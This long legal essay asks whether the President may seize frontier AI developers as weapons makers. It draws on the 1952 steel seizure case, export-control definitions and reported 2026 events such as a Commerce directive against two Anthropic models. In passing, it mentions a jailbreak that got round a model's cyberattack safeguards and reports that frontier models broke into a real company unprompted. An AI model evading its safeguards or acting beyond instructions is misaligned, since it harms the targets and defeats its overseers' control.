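# Frontier AI as a weapon and the Commander-in-Chief's claim over its development

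## The claim and the 1952 steel seizure

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (the steel case) is the leading constitutional precedent for deciding how far the President of the United States can control private companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry S. Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop arms production. Congress had passed no law allowing the seizure, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him.

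The AI companies in question are frontier developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that train frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A frontier model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as a paragraph, a computer program or the next step in a task. Engineers train it by running enormous amounts of data through the function and gradually adjusting its internal numbers to improve the outputs. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are stored as computer files. Anyone who has those files and enough computing power can run the model without the help or consent of the company that made it.

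A *takeover* is any order that puts a private developer's facilities, models or staff under government direction against the developer's will. The government might want the data centers, the model weights, or the staff who know how to build the next model.

### The argument in four premises

Lawyers call a power inherent when the President claims it directly from the Constitution, without a statute. The argument that he has an inherent power to take over a frontier developer runs as follows.

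1. Frontier models are weapons. The case for this rests on what the models can do, for instance in attacks on computer systems. Two sections test it: *How American law decides what counts as a weapon* and *What frontier models do as weapons and as civilian software*.
2. The President commands the nation's weapons. Under the Commander-in-Chief Clause, in Article II, section 2 of the Constitution, he "shall be Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy of the United States", and of the state militias when they are in federal service. The Framers wrote there of forces and not of arms, so the premise already contains a step of interpretation. Its test comes in *Where military command ends and Congress's power over arms begins*.
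3. That command reaches the private firms that develop the weapons. The historical record on this is in *How presidents took control of arms makers and the atomic bomb*, and the recent litigation in *The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the courts*.
4. So the steel case, which concerned domestic economic regulation, does not apply. The facts and opinions of that case follow below, and *Four takeovers tested against the steel case* applies them to AI developers.

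If all this holds, the President may take control of a frontier developer without asking Congress. The opposing view is that a frontier model is general-purpose software and its developer is a civilian business, so the President needs a statute to take it over, just as Truman needed one to seize the steel mills.

Even if a frontier model is a weapon, it does not follow that the President commands its development. Private companies build missiles and warplanes, and nobody thinks a missile factory comes under the President's orders merely because of what it makes. Supporters of the claim must explain why command over a weapon extends to its maker. They must also read the 1952 steel case as one in which weapons were not really at issue, and the record of the case can settle whether that reading is correct.

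### The dispute and the seizure

The Korean War began in the summer of 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea, according to Annenberg Classroom. The United States sent troops in support of the United Nations. Congress never declared war, but it paid for the fighting and passed laws to support it. One of them, the Defense Production Act of 1950, let the President give priority to defense orders, allocate scarce materials, and stabilize wages and prices. That December, Truman proclaimed a national emergency.

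According to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, the steelworkers sought a new contract in November 1951, and the companies asked the government to approve steep price increases, ostensibly to pay for it. The Office of Price Stabilization pared back the request, and the talks stalled. On 18 December the United Steelworkers gave notice of a strike at the end of the month. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union held off while the Board worked. When the Board reported on 20 March 1952, the union accepted its recommendations but the companies rejected them. On 4 April the union called a nationwide strike, to begin at 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

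Truman could have acted under existing statutes. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, he could have asked a court to halt the strike for up to 80 days, but he disliked that law, which Congress had passed over his veto, and his administration blamed the companies more than the union. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President could place compulsory orders for goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and could seize a plant that failed to fill them. Truman's administration placed no such orders with the mills because it thought the procedure too slow and the outcome too uncertain.

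Instead, a few hours before the deadline on 8 April, he signed an order on his own authority. In the preamble to *Executive Order 10340* (Truman Library), he invoked the emergency of 1950 and the fighting in Korea, and called steel indispensable to nearly all weapons, to the atomic program and to the civilian economy on which military strength depended. He named no statute as his authority, citing only the Constitution and laws in general, and his offices of President and Commander in Chief. He directed Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take possession of the mills, run them, and set the terms of employment. That evening he told the nation that, with American troops facing the enemy, he would be failing his oath if he did not do whatever was required to get them weapons and ammunition (Truman Library, 1952).

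Little changed inside the mills at first. Sawyer telegraphed the company presidents, appointed each of them "Operating Manager for the United States", and told them to fly the flag, post a notice, keep separate books and otherwise carry on as before. Some of the plants on his list did not make steel. E. J. Lavino and Company made heat-resistant furnace materials and an alloy used in steel, and sold much of its output outside the industry. Sawyer kept its plants because he expected strikes there too. The military rationale had by then been extended from weapons to the steel used in them, and then to a supplier of the steelmakers.

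Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. He wrote again on 21 April, saying he was ready to abide by whatever it decided, but Congress took no action.

The companies went to court at once. One judge refused them a temporary order, and the case passed to District Judge David Pine. The government's lawyer, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge, agreed before Pine that his argument meant the Constitution limited the powers of Congress and the courts but not those of the executive. Truman later distanced himself from that position. Pine described the seizure order as one to take possession of the plants, operate them and prescribe conditions of employment. He granted a preliminary injunction on 30 April, and the Court of Appeals suspended it the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard argument on 12 and 13 May, and upheld Pine's injunction by six votes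 to three on 2 June. It held that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave the President power to seize the mills. Truman returned them to their owners, and the strike lasted until 24 July.

### The sworn evidence on weapons

Sawyer's lawyers defended the seizure with sworn statements from the officials who ran the defense program. In the fullest of these, Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett swore that military goods were taking 13.5 percent of the country's carbon steel, 36.6 percent of its alloy steel, 32.4 percent of its stainless steel and 84 percent of its superalloys, and that no one could build a jet engine without high-alloy steel. Ammunition took 35 percent of one form of steel, and four-fifths of that ammunition went to Korea, where Lovett said the American army was holding the line "with ammunition and not with the lives of our troops".

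Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, swore that the nuclear program needed steel. The Commission was building plants in South Carolina, Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere to make material for atomic weapons. Dean said that construction required virtually every kind of steel, that stocks at the sites were abnormally low, and that delay would prevent the Commission from raising weapons production to the rate the President had set.

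Manly Fleischmann, who headed the Defense Production Administration, estimated that military production took more than 20 percent of all steel output. Henry Fowler of the National Production Authority, counting only direct shipments, reported that the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission received about 936,000 tons out of 6.4 million in February 1952, or roughly 15 percent.

The companies did not contest any of this. In the text of the opinions at FindLaw, Chief Justice Fred Vinson calls the affidavits uncontroverted and says the companies had suggested no basis for doubting the danger. So the Court decided the case on the assumption that a strike would cut the supply of ammunition to soldiers in combat and slow the building of atomic bombs. It rejected the government's military argument even though the Secretary of Defense had supported it with sworn evidence.

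The government also had a theory to go with the facts. Truman had sent the troops to Korea by an exercise of his own constitutional powers, the Solicitor General argued in his brief, and their safety and effectiveness depended on steel; this was perhaps the most forceful illustration of how far presidential power extended. The modern argument about AI has much the same shape. It starts from the President's undoubted command of the armed forces, moves to the things those forces depend on, and ends at a private company. (Justice Jackson's reply belongs with the law of military command, in a later section.)

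Two differences remain. First, steel was an ingredient in weapons, whereas under the modern argument a frontier model is the weapon itself. This distinction is real and probably the best available, though it depends entirely on the premise that models are weapons. But by Fleischmann's and Fowler's figures, about four-fifths of American steel went to uses other than direct military production. If that made the mills a civilian industry, a developer with mostly civilian customers looks much like a steel company. Second, the Solicitor General disclaimed any reliance on the powers that flow from a declared war, so the Court never ruled on a seizure under those powers.

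### Why Truman lost

Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, and four colleagues joined it. A sixth justice, Tom Clark, agreed only with the result. Black reasoned that the President's power to issue the order had to come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government had dismissed the procedure in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It admitted that it had not met the conditions of the seizure statutes then in force, so the power had to come from the Constitution.

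The government defended the seizure under the Commander-in-Chief Clause by citing cases that upheld broad powers for officers engaged in day-to-day fighting in a theater of war, the area where armies are in combat. Black found those cases irrelevant. Even if "theater of war" is "an expanding concept", he wrote, military command does not entitle a President to seize private plants because a labor dispute threatens to shut them. He called that "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

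How much that sentence decides for AI depends on which half of it one stresses. Black did tie it to labor disputes, and Truman's order did authorize Sawyer to set terms of employment, so a defender of the modern argument has some basis for calling the steel case a ruling on economic regulation. But Black gave a more general reason for the result. He saw the order as lawmaking, whatever its subject, because it set out a policy, gave reasons for it as a statute would, and authorized an official to make further rules. He wrote that Congress had the power to authorize the taking of private property for public use, and that the Constitution does not put this power under "presidential or military supervision or control". His reasoning does not depend on how near the seized property was to the battlefield, so a cautious lawyer might not rely much on the word "labor".

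Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black but reasoned from the history of legislation. He found that Congress had authorized seizures of industrial facilities at least 16 times since 1916, each time with limits, such as a defined emergency, a fixed period, or a condition that the owner had first failed to meet the government's needs. In 1947, while drafting the Taft-Hartley Act, Congress considered giving the President a general power to seize plants in a national emergency caused by a strike, but decided against it. The House voted down one such amendment by more than three to one. Congress preferred that the President come back and ask for the power case by case. For Frankfurter this was as decisive as an express prohibition. He also looked for a settled practice of seizures without statutory authority, since a long, unbroken practice known to Congress can shape the meaning of "executive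 Power". He found only three comparable seizures, all between June and December 1941, including one of an aircraft plant, and he thought they were too few to establish such a practice.

The modern argument does have some room here. In 1947 Congress refused to grant a power to seize plants shut down by labor disputes, but a President who took over an AI developer would not be trying to end a strike. Frankfurter expressly left open what power a President would have if no legislation touched the matter, and whether a President could carry out a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Under his opinion, the question is what Congress has enacted, or refused to enact, on government control of AI developers.

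Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence turned that inquiry into a scale, which later courts and scholars have found more useful than anything in Black's opinion. Jackson wrote that presidential powers rise and fall with the position Congress has taken, and he sorted the possibilities into three categories.

The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, expressly or implicitly, because he then has his own authority plus all that Congress can delegate. For example, President Franklin Roosevelt banned certain arms sales in 1934 under a joint resolution of Congress, and the Court upheld the ban in *Curtiss-Wright*.

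When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the President can rely only on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the President and Congress may share authority or it may be unclear who has it. Jackson's example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. The Constitution allows suspension in some circumstances but does not specify who may order it. Lincoln ordered it himself, and Congress eventually ratified his action.

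When the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. A court can side with him only by holding that Congress may not act on the matter. Jackson's example was Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Court had found contrary to the policy of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the same category.

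Jackson's reasons for placing it there matter for the claim about AI. The government had conceded that no statute authorized the seizure. Congress had laid down three policies on taking private plants, and Truman had followed none of them. One, in the Taft-Hartley Act, covered threats to the general economy. The other two concerned the government's own needs and had nothing to do with labor relations. They provided for seizing a plant that failed to fill compulsory orders and for condemnation, the formal taking of property with compensation. For Jackson, at least, the case was partly about how the government may obtain what its armed forces need, which makes it hard to treat the whole decision as one about domestic economic regulation.

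The other justices in the majority left more questions open. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that a seizure is a taking for which the Constitution requires compensation, and that only the branch able to pay can authorize it. He put wartime seizures connected to military operations in a different category. Justice Harold Burton stressed that Congress had prescribed procedures and that the country did not face an imminent invasion or threatened attack; he declined to say what the President could do if it did. Clark, Truman's former Attorney General, believed that the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in a grave emergency. He voted against the seizure because he believed the President must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for the kind of crisis at hand.

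Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, counts only Black and Douglas as insisting on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a presidential seizure. FindLaw's summary, that Article II does not authorize the President or the Commander in Chief to seize industries as necessary, fits Black's opinion better than it fits the majority's six votes as a whole. Clark and the three dissenters, four of the nine justices, accepted that the President has some power to act in an emergency on which Congress has not legislated, and Burton and Frankfurter reserved the point. A defender of a government takeover of AI can fairly say that the steel case did not abolish inherent presidential power, but that argument concerns emergencies on which Congress has been silent, whether or not the thing seized is a weapon.

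### The dissent

Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, would have upheld the seizure. He began by noting that Congress had approved mutual-defense treaties, authorized a draft, and appropriated $130 billion for American defense and military aid to allies since June 1950. All of that needed steel, and the President had a duty to carry it out. Vinson wrote that the companies' view left the President "powerless at the very moment when the need for action may be most pressing". He also cited a long list of precedents. George Washington had called out the militia to enforce the revenue laws in Pennsylvania, and Lincoln had seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to the capital without a statute, though Congress confirmed that seizure months later.

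Vinson's dissent is the strongest judicial support that the steel case offers for presidential control of an industry, but it falls short of the modern claim. He defended a President who acts to save programs that Congress has already enacted, at least "until Congress could act", and Truman had told Congress that he would accept its decision. Vinson did not argue that the Commander in Chief controls arms production simply because it involves arms. He also relied on the scale of the shutdown. He wrote that the case did not raise the seizure of a farm, a corner grocery or even a single industrial plant, because without the order the nation's entire basic steel production would have stopped. A frontier developer is one company among several, so by that measure it looks more like the single plant, unless its model can do something the country needs and no rival's model can.

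## How American law decides what counts as a weapon

The argument for presidential control assumes that frontier models are weapons, but American law has no single definition of a weapon. Congress and federal agencies have written several, mostly to settle who must approve an export. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, the main division is between defense items, which appear on the Munitions List or match the performance of something on it, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The State Department controls defense items, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use goods. The armed forces have another definition for their own lawyers to use.

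These tests give very different results for the program that steers a missile, the encryption software of the 1990s, and a general-purpose frontier model.

### The Munitions List

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the State Department keeps a list of defense articles in 21 categories. *General Policies and Processes*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), explains how to read the list. Each category usually lists finished articles first, then major systems and parts, and finally technical data. An article is on the list if a category names it or if it fits a catch-all entry for things "specially designed" for some listed purpose.

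Missile-guidance software is easy to classify because Category IV of the U.S. Munitions List covers guided missiles, the guidance systems built for them, and the related software. No category explicitly includes general-purpose AI models.

The State Department can add to the list, though, and its criteria are broad. Under section 120.3 of its regulations (eCFR, *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*), an item may become a defense article if it performs as well as one already listed. It also becomes one if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". Such an item goes into Category XXI until the department writes a proper entry for it.

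The words "critical military or intelligence advantage" are the first premise's strongest support in existing law. A model that can find unknown flaws in other people's software and write working attacks on them might well give an intelligence service that kind of advantage. The next section examines how well current models do this. The developer could not answer simply that nearly all its customers are civilians, because a note to section 120.3 provides that an article's intended use after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor.

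Officials decide case by case, considering what the article can do and how other nations control it. The State Department consults the Department of War and Commerce, and a company that has asked for a ruling can appeal twice within the State Department. Its chances in court are poor, because the department treats its decisions under the Act as foreign affairs and therefore exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging an agency. A President could therefore probably designate a frontier model a defense article under the statute, and the designation might well survive a challenge.

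He would also create an awkward regulatory problem, because a listed article stays under control when someone builds it into an unlisted product. That is manageable for a guidance chip, but companies build frontier models into office software, customer-service systems and programming tools, and the controls would still apply to the model in all of them.

The Munitions List is also a poor guide to what is a weapon in the ordinary sense. It still includes some body armor, but most non-automatic rifles and pistols, including semi-automatic ones, moved to the Commerce Department's list in March 2020. These guns are still weapons; the government decided only that Commerce should license their export instead of the State Department.

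### Software "specially designed" for arms

The phrase "specially designed" matters only where an entry on the list uses it. Its definition, section 120.41 in eCFR's *Specially designed*, starts broad and then excludes much of what it first covers. Software is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance that the list controls, or if it is for use in or with a defense article. Read alone, the second test could cover a frontier model as soon as the Army ran it inside a targeting system.

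Software falls outside the definition in two cases. The first is when its developer knew, while making it, that people would use it with both listed defense articles and unlisted products. The second is when the developer made it as general-purpose software, with no particular product or type of product in mind. Neither exclusion covers missile-guidance software. A frontier developer with a military contract might have trouble qualifying for the second, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, but the first describes its position rather well.

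The developer has to prove this from documents written at the time, such as design papers, marketing plans and contracts. A company that trained a model for sale to the public should have plenty of these. If it then adapted the model solely for a weapons program, the documents for that version would show that purpose, so the adapted version could count as a weapon even if the original did not. The exclusions also do not help if the State Department names the software on the list or finds that it gives a critical advantage.

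### The dual-use definition

The test a frontier model meets most easily is the one for dual-use items in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that Act, an item is dual-use if it has civilian applications and also military, terrorism, law-enforcement or weapons-of-mass-destruction applications. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology. A model that drafts contracts and also looks for flaws in a foreign network plainly fits this definition.

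A truck also meets this definition, which is so wide that meeting it proves little about how dangerous a thing is. The definition does not by itself require anyone to get a license. The Commerce Department has to impose that requirement, usually through an entry on its own list, the Commerce Control List.

Congress stated in the 2018 Act that export controls should be used "only to the extent necessary" and after full consideration of their effect on the economy. It also listed the harms the controls should prevent, including the use of an item in activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure. So Congress had something very like a cyberattack in mind when it wrote the law for civilian technology with military uses. That makes it hard to argue that the ability to attack a power grid is enough on its own to put software under the law of arms instead.

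### The armed forces' own definition

Before the armed forces acquire a new weapon, their lawyers must check that it is consistent with the law of war, so they need a definition of a weapon. Air Force Instruction 51-402 of 2011, since replaced, defined a weapon as a device designed to hurt or disable people, or to destroy, damage or disable property. It separately defined "cyber capabilities" as software intended to disrupt or destroy an adversary's systems or data. That category excluded tools meant only to get inside a system and collect information.

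Whether a device qualifies as a cyber capability depends on its purpose. A general-purpose model does not qualify, because its maker did not design it to damage anything. An attack program that the Air Force built on top of the model would qualify, and Air Force lawyers would have to review it. The review is part of the military's own acquisition process, so a company does not come under it simply by making something dangerous.

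| Test | Missile-guidance software | 1990s commercial encryption | General-purpose frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions List | On it | On it until the end of 1996 | Not on it; the State Department could add it for "critical advantage" |
| "Specially designed" (today's wording) | Yes | No, if the developer's records show general or mixed use | No, on the same condition |
| Dual-use | Normally no | Yes | Yes |
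| Armed forces' review | Yes, as part of the missile | No | No, but an attack tool built from it would need review |

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software stands out in that table because it does not injure anyone. It scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, and by the 1990s businesses needed it to send payments over the internet. The government nevertheless treated it as a munition. Soldiers, diplomats and spies had long been its main users, and strong encryption in foreign hands made the work of American intelligence harder. Category XIII of the Munitions List included cryptographic software able to keep information secret, and companies generally needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad.

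Encryption software would have failed the general test for munitions in the 1990s. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (1999), an article belonged on the munitions list only if it was specifically designed or adapted for a military application. It also had to either lack predominant civil applications and civilian equivalents or have significant military or intelligence uses. A program written to protect bank transfers was not designed for the military, but it still counted as a munition because the list named encryption. Today's "critical advantage" test drops the requirement of military design, so the law is now more open to treating civilian software as a munition than it was when encryption was on the list.

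By 1996 this position was hard to defend. Foreign companies were selling their own encryption, American software firms complained of lost sales, and the National Research Council, in a report Congress had requested, recommended looser controls. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had also sued over the State Department's demand that he get a license to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In April a federal judge in California ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional as applied to source code.

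Between those two rulings, on 15 November, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 and a memorandum that moved commercial encryption, but not products designed for military use, to the Commerce Control List. The transfer took effect at the end of December. Clinton wrote in the order that encryption software needed controls because of its "functional capacity", whatever informational value it might have. Exporters of strong encryption still needed licenses, and the larger relaxation of the rules came only in 2000.

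Both sides of the AI argument can use this history. The government has treated general-purpose software as a munition for years at a time, so it would not be absurd to treat a frontier model the same way. But the label gave the government little power over what companies built. Encryption was a listed munition for most of this period, yet the Clinton administration still bargained with the companies that made it. The administration badly wanted a way to read encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, for which the government would hold spare keys, and had to ask manufacturers to adopt it. In 1996 it offered easier export licenses to companies that promised to build in a means of recovering keys.

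### The first rules for frontier models

The Biden administration was the first to put frontier models on a control list, and it chose the Commerce Department's. On 13 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, released what is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule added an entry, 4E091, covering the weights of models trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more computer operations. Sending such weights to any foreign country would require a license, and for most countries the Bureau would apply a presumption of refusal.

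The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any unpublished model trained with less computing power than the published model that used the most. When the Bureau issued the rule, it did not believe any existing model met the criteria, but it expected some would soon.

The official summary of the 2025 rule in the Federal Register describes what it controls as "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". So even an administration worried enough to restrict frontier weights worldwide classed them as civilian technology with military uses. The rule also used the amount of training as a proxy for danger, so it could be applied without determining what a model can do, which is the State Department's test for a new defense article.

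The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it. The entry stayed in the regulations until Commerce formally removed it in November 2026.

Trump began with a voluntary scheme. On 2 June 2026 he signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which invited developers to show their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), he had dropped a near-identical version in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected to its 90-day review. The order also told security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model counts as "frontier". It disclaims any "mandatory governmental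 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?* (Brown).

Three days later Trump signed a directive on military AI. Buntz describes its purpose as getting the most advanced and reliable systems to American troops and intelligence officers while ensuring responsible use. In that description, the government is a customer equipping its own forces. This is consistent with seeing frontier models as useful in war, but it doesn't make their developers part of the military.

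### The June 2026 export directive

A week after the military directive, the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. Fable 5 was on general release. Mythos 5, which went to far fewer users, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. In the letter, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, required a license before any foreign national could use the models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s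 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. It understood that the government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company said the technique it had seen was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a clear statutory process.

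Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of Commerce's regulations lets the Bureau tell a company privately that it needs a license because its product may reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Both provisions belong to the law of dual-use goods. This was the government's most forceful act yet against a frontier model, and although the government feared what the model could do in an attack, the Secretary treated the model as civilian technology.

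The directive's legal basis was uncertain even under that law. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But its lawyers know of no precedent for applying a rule aimed at particular countries to all foreigners. They also note that the Bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that Congress did not think the Bureau already had it.

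Under Commerce's rules, giving technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or code. The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a copy on them. The essay responds that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet Commerce does not treat supplying finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export of this kind. Handing over the weights themselves probably would count.

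The essay also discusses a suggestion by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that controls might apply to a model's individual answers. If a model gave a foreign user information necessary to build a controlled item, that answer could itself be controlled technology. This is a promising way to restrict dangerous uses without classifying the whole model. Lutnick instead restricted the models by name and identified no controlled items that the models would help anyone build.

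Export lawyers disagreed about the directive. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive and called a frontier model "exactly the kind of dual-use capability the regime exists to govern." That argument is a good defense of the directive, but it doesn't support the claim that models are weapons under military command, because it rests on the Commerce Department's authority over civilian goods.

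The courts had little time to decide who was right. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic had dealt with the risks that worried the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

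In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Trump had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before the letter, but only for his own order, and Commerce could still threaten to use the export laws against a developer that stayed out of the voluntary scheme.

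### New names and a missing entry

Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order changes no statute and puts no duties on private companies. For now, the new term has the old statutory meaning, which has nothing to do with weapons. The order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. If Congress defined the most capable models as defense articles, the first premise would be much stronger, but it would then rest on an act of Congress.

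On the same day, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". A President who believed he already commanded these companies would not have needed their signatures, though he might still have wanted them.

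In November Commerce issued a rule on advanced chips and the data centers that rent out their computing power. It requires licenses for chips going to data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the 2018 Act gives Commerce power over remote computing at all. More important for frontier models, the rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule from 19 November and removed entry 4E091, which was written for frontier model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Commerce put nothing comparable in its place, so the government's latest formal decision controls the hardware but leaves the models without a specific control.

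None of this proves that a frontier model is not a weapon. These lists exist to manage exports, and officials leave things off for commercial and diplomatic reasons. A supporter of the President's claim can fairly reply that a thing is a weapon if it works as one, and that the President's constitutional power does not depend on whether the State Department has updated a list. But then the first premise has to rest on what the models do, because the government's own classifications do not support it.

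### What a weapon label does

If the State Department put a frontier model on the Munitions List, the regulations in the eCFR would require the developer to register with the department even if it never exported anything. The developer would need approval before sending the model abroad or giving technical data about it to a foreign employee in the United States. It would have to keep records when it relied on an exemption, and violations could bring penalties under the Arms Export Control Act. The department could suspend or revoke a license without notice whenever it considered this advisable for national security or foreign policy.

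This would severely affect a company with customers and engineers from all over the world. The directive of June 2026 showed some of this effect, when a licensing requirement for foreigners led to Americans losing access to two models as well. A President could do a frontier developer great harm with the export laws alone, or threaten to use them to get cooperation.

But the power to stop a company from exporting its product is different from the power to run the company. The registration and licensing rules don't let an official take the weights, choose what the next model is trained to do, or give orders to the staff. Lutnick told Anthropic whom it could not serve, but he did not take over the company the way Sawyer took over the steel mills.

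The President's control over arms exports also comes from Congress. The Arms Export Control Act, which the regulations cite as their authority, authorizes him to control the import and export of defense articles. When he uses that power, he is in the first and strongest of Jackson's three categories. The Act does not authorize him to take over a manufacturer because its product is a defense article, so he would need other authority to do that.

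Classifying a product as a weapon does little to change who controls the company that makes it. Private companies make most American weapons. Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter, and General Dynamics builds the Abrams tank. Both must register with the State Department and work under detailed military contracts, but their directors answer to shareholders, and an Air Force general cannot order Lockheed to build a different aircraft. If the government wants something else, it negotiates a new contract or uses a power Congress has given it, such as the priority for defense orders under the Defense Production Act. Congress made nuclear weapons the major exception to private control by statute in 1946.

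## What frontier models do as weapons and as civilian software

The government lists frontier models as civilian technology, so anyone who wants to call them weapons has to argue from what the models do. The evidence for this grew in 2026, when frontier models completed simulated attacks on company networks, broke into a real company without anyone telling them to, and reportedly helped American forces choose targets in Iran. In the same months, a very large number of people used them to draft emails, write software and do homework.

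Whether something is a weapon in the ordinary sense depends on what its makers designed it for, what harm it can do without further parts, whether anyone can separate its military capability from its civilian one, and how much of its use is military. A cruise missile and a ton of steel are opposites in all these respects. Engineers design the missile to destroy a target, it needs little more than a launcher, it has no civilian function, and only armed forces buy it. Steel does no harm until someone makes it into something else, and most of it never becomes a weapon. Frontier models fit neither pattern, so people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether to call them weapons.

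### What developers build the models for

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes Anthropic's Claude as a foundation model, one trained on massive datasets to perform general tasks such as producing text and working with images. The ability to attack computers seems to be largely a by-product of this general training, and especially of skill at programming. A model that can read a large program and work out why it crashes can often work out how an intruder might exploit the crash. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the first public warning about the company's model GPT-6 Astra, reported advances in coding and cybersecurity together.

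A frontier model is designed for very different purposes than a missile, but users can put it to uses its maker never intended. The hijackers of September 2001 used four airliners as weapons. Although the attacks showed that airliners could be dangerous, no one concluded that aircraft makers now came under military command, and Congress responded with a statute on airport security.

The armed forces are also getting their own versions of frontier models. Vincent (2026) reported on early deployments of "military-tuned" models in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On this measure, a version that a developer adapted for combat would be closer to a missile than the original model is. But the deployments Vincent described were "enterprise" ones, a word that usually refers to the ordinary work of a large organization.

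### Simulated attacks on company networks

The case for calling a model a weapon is strongest in computer attacks, where the model's own output can do the damage. Some of the best public tests come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and had models attempt a 32-step attack on it, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The Institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

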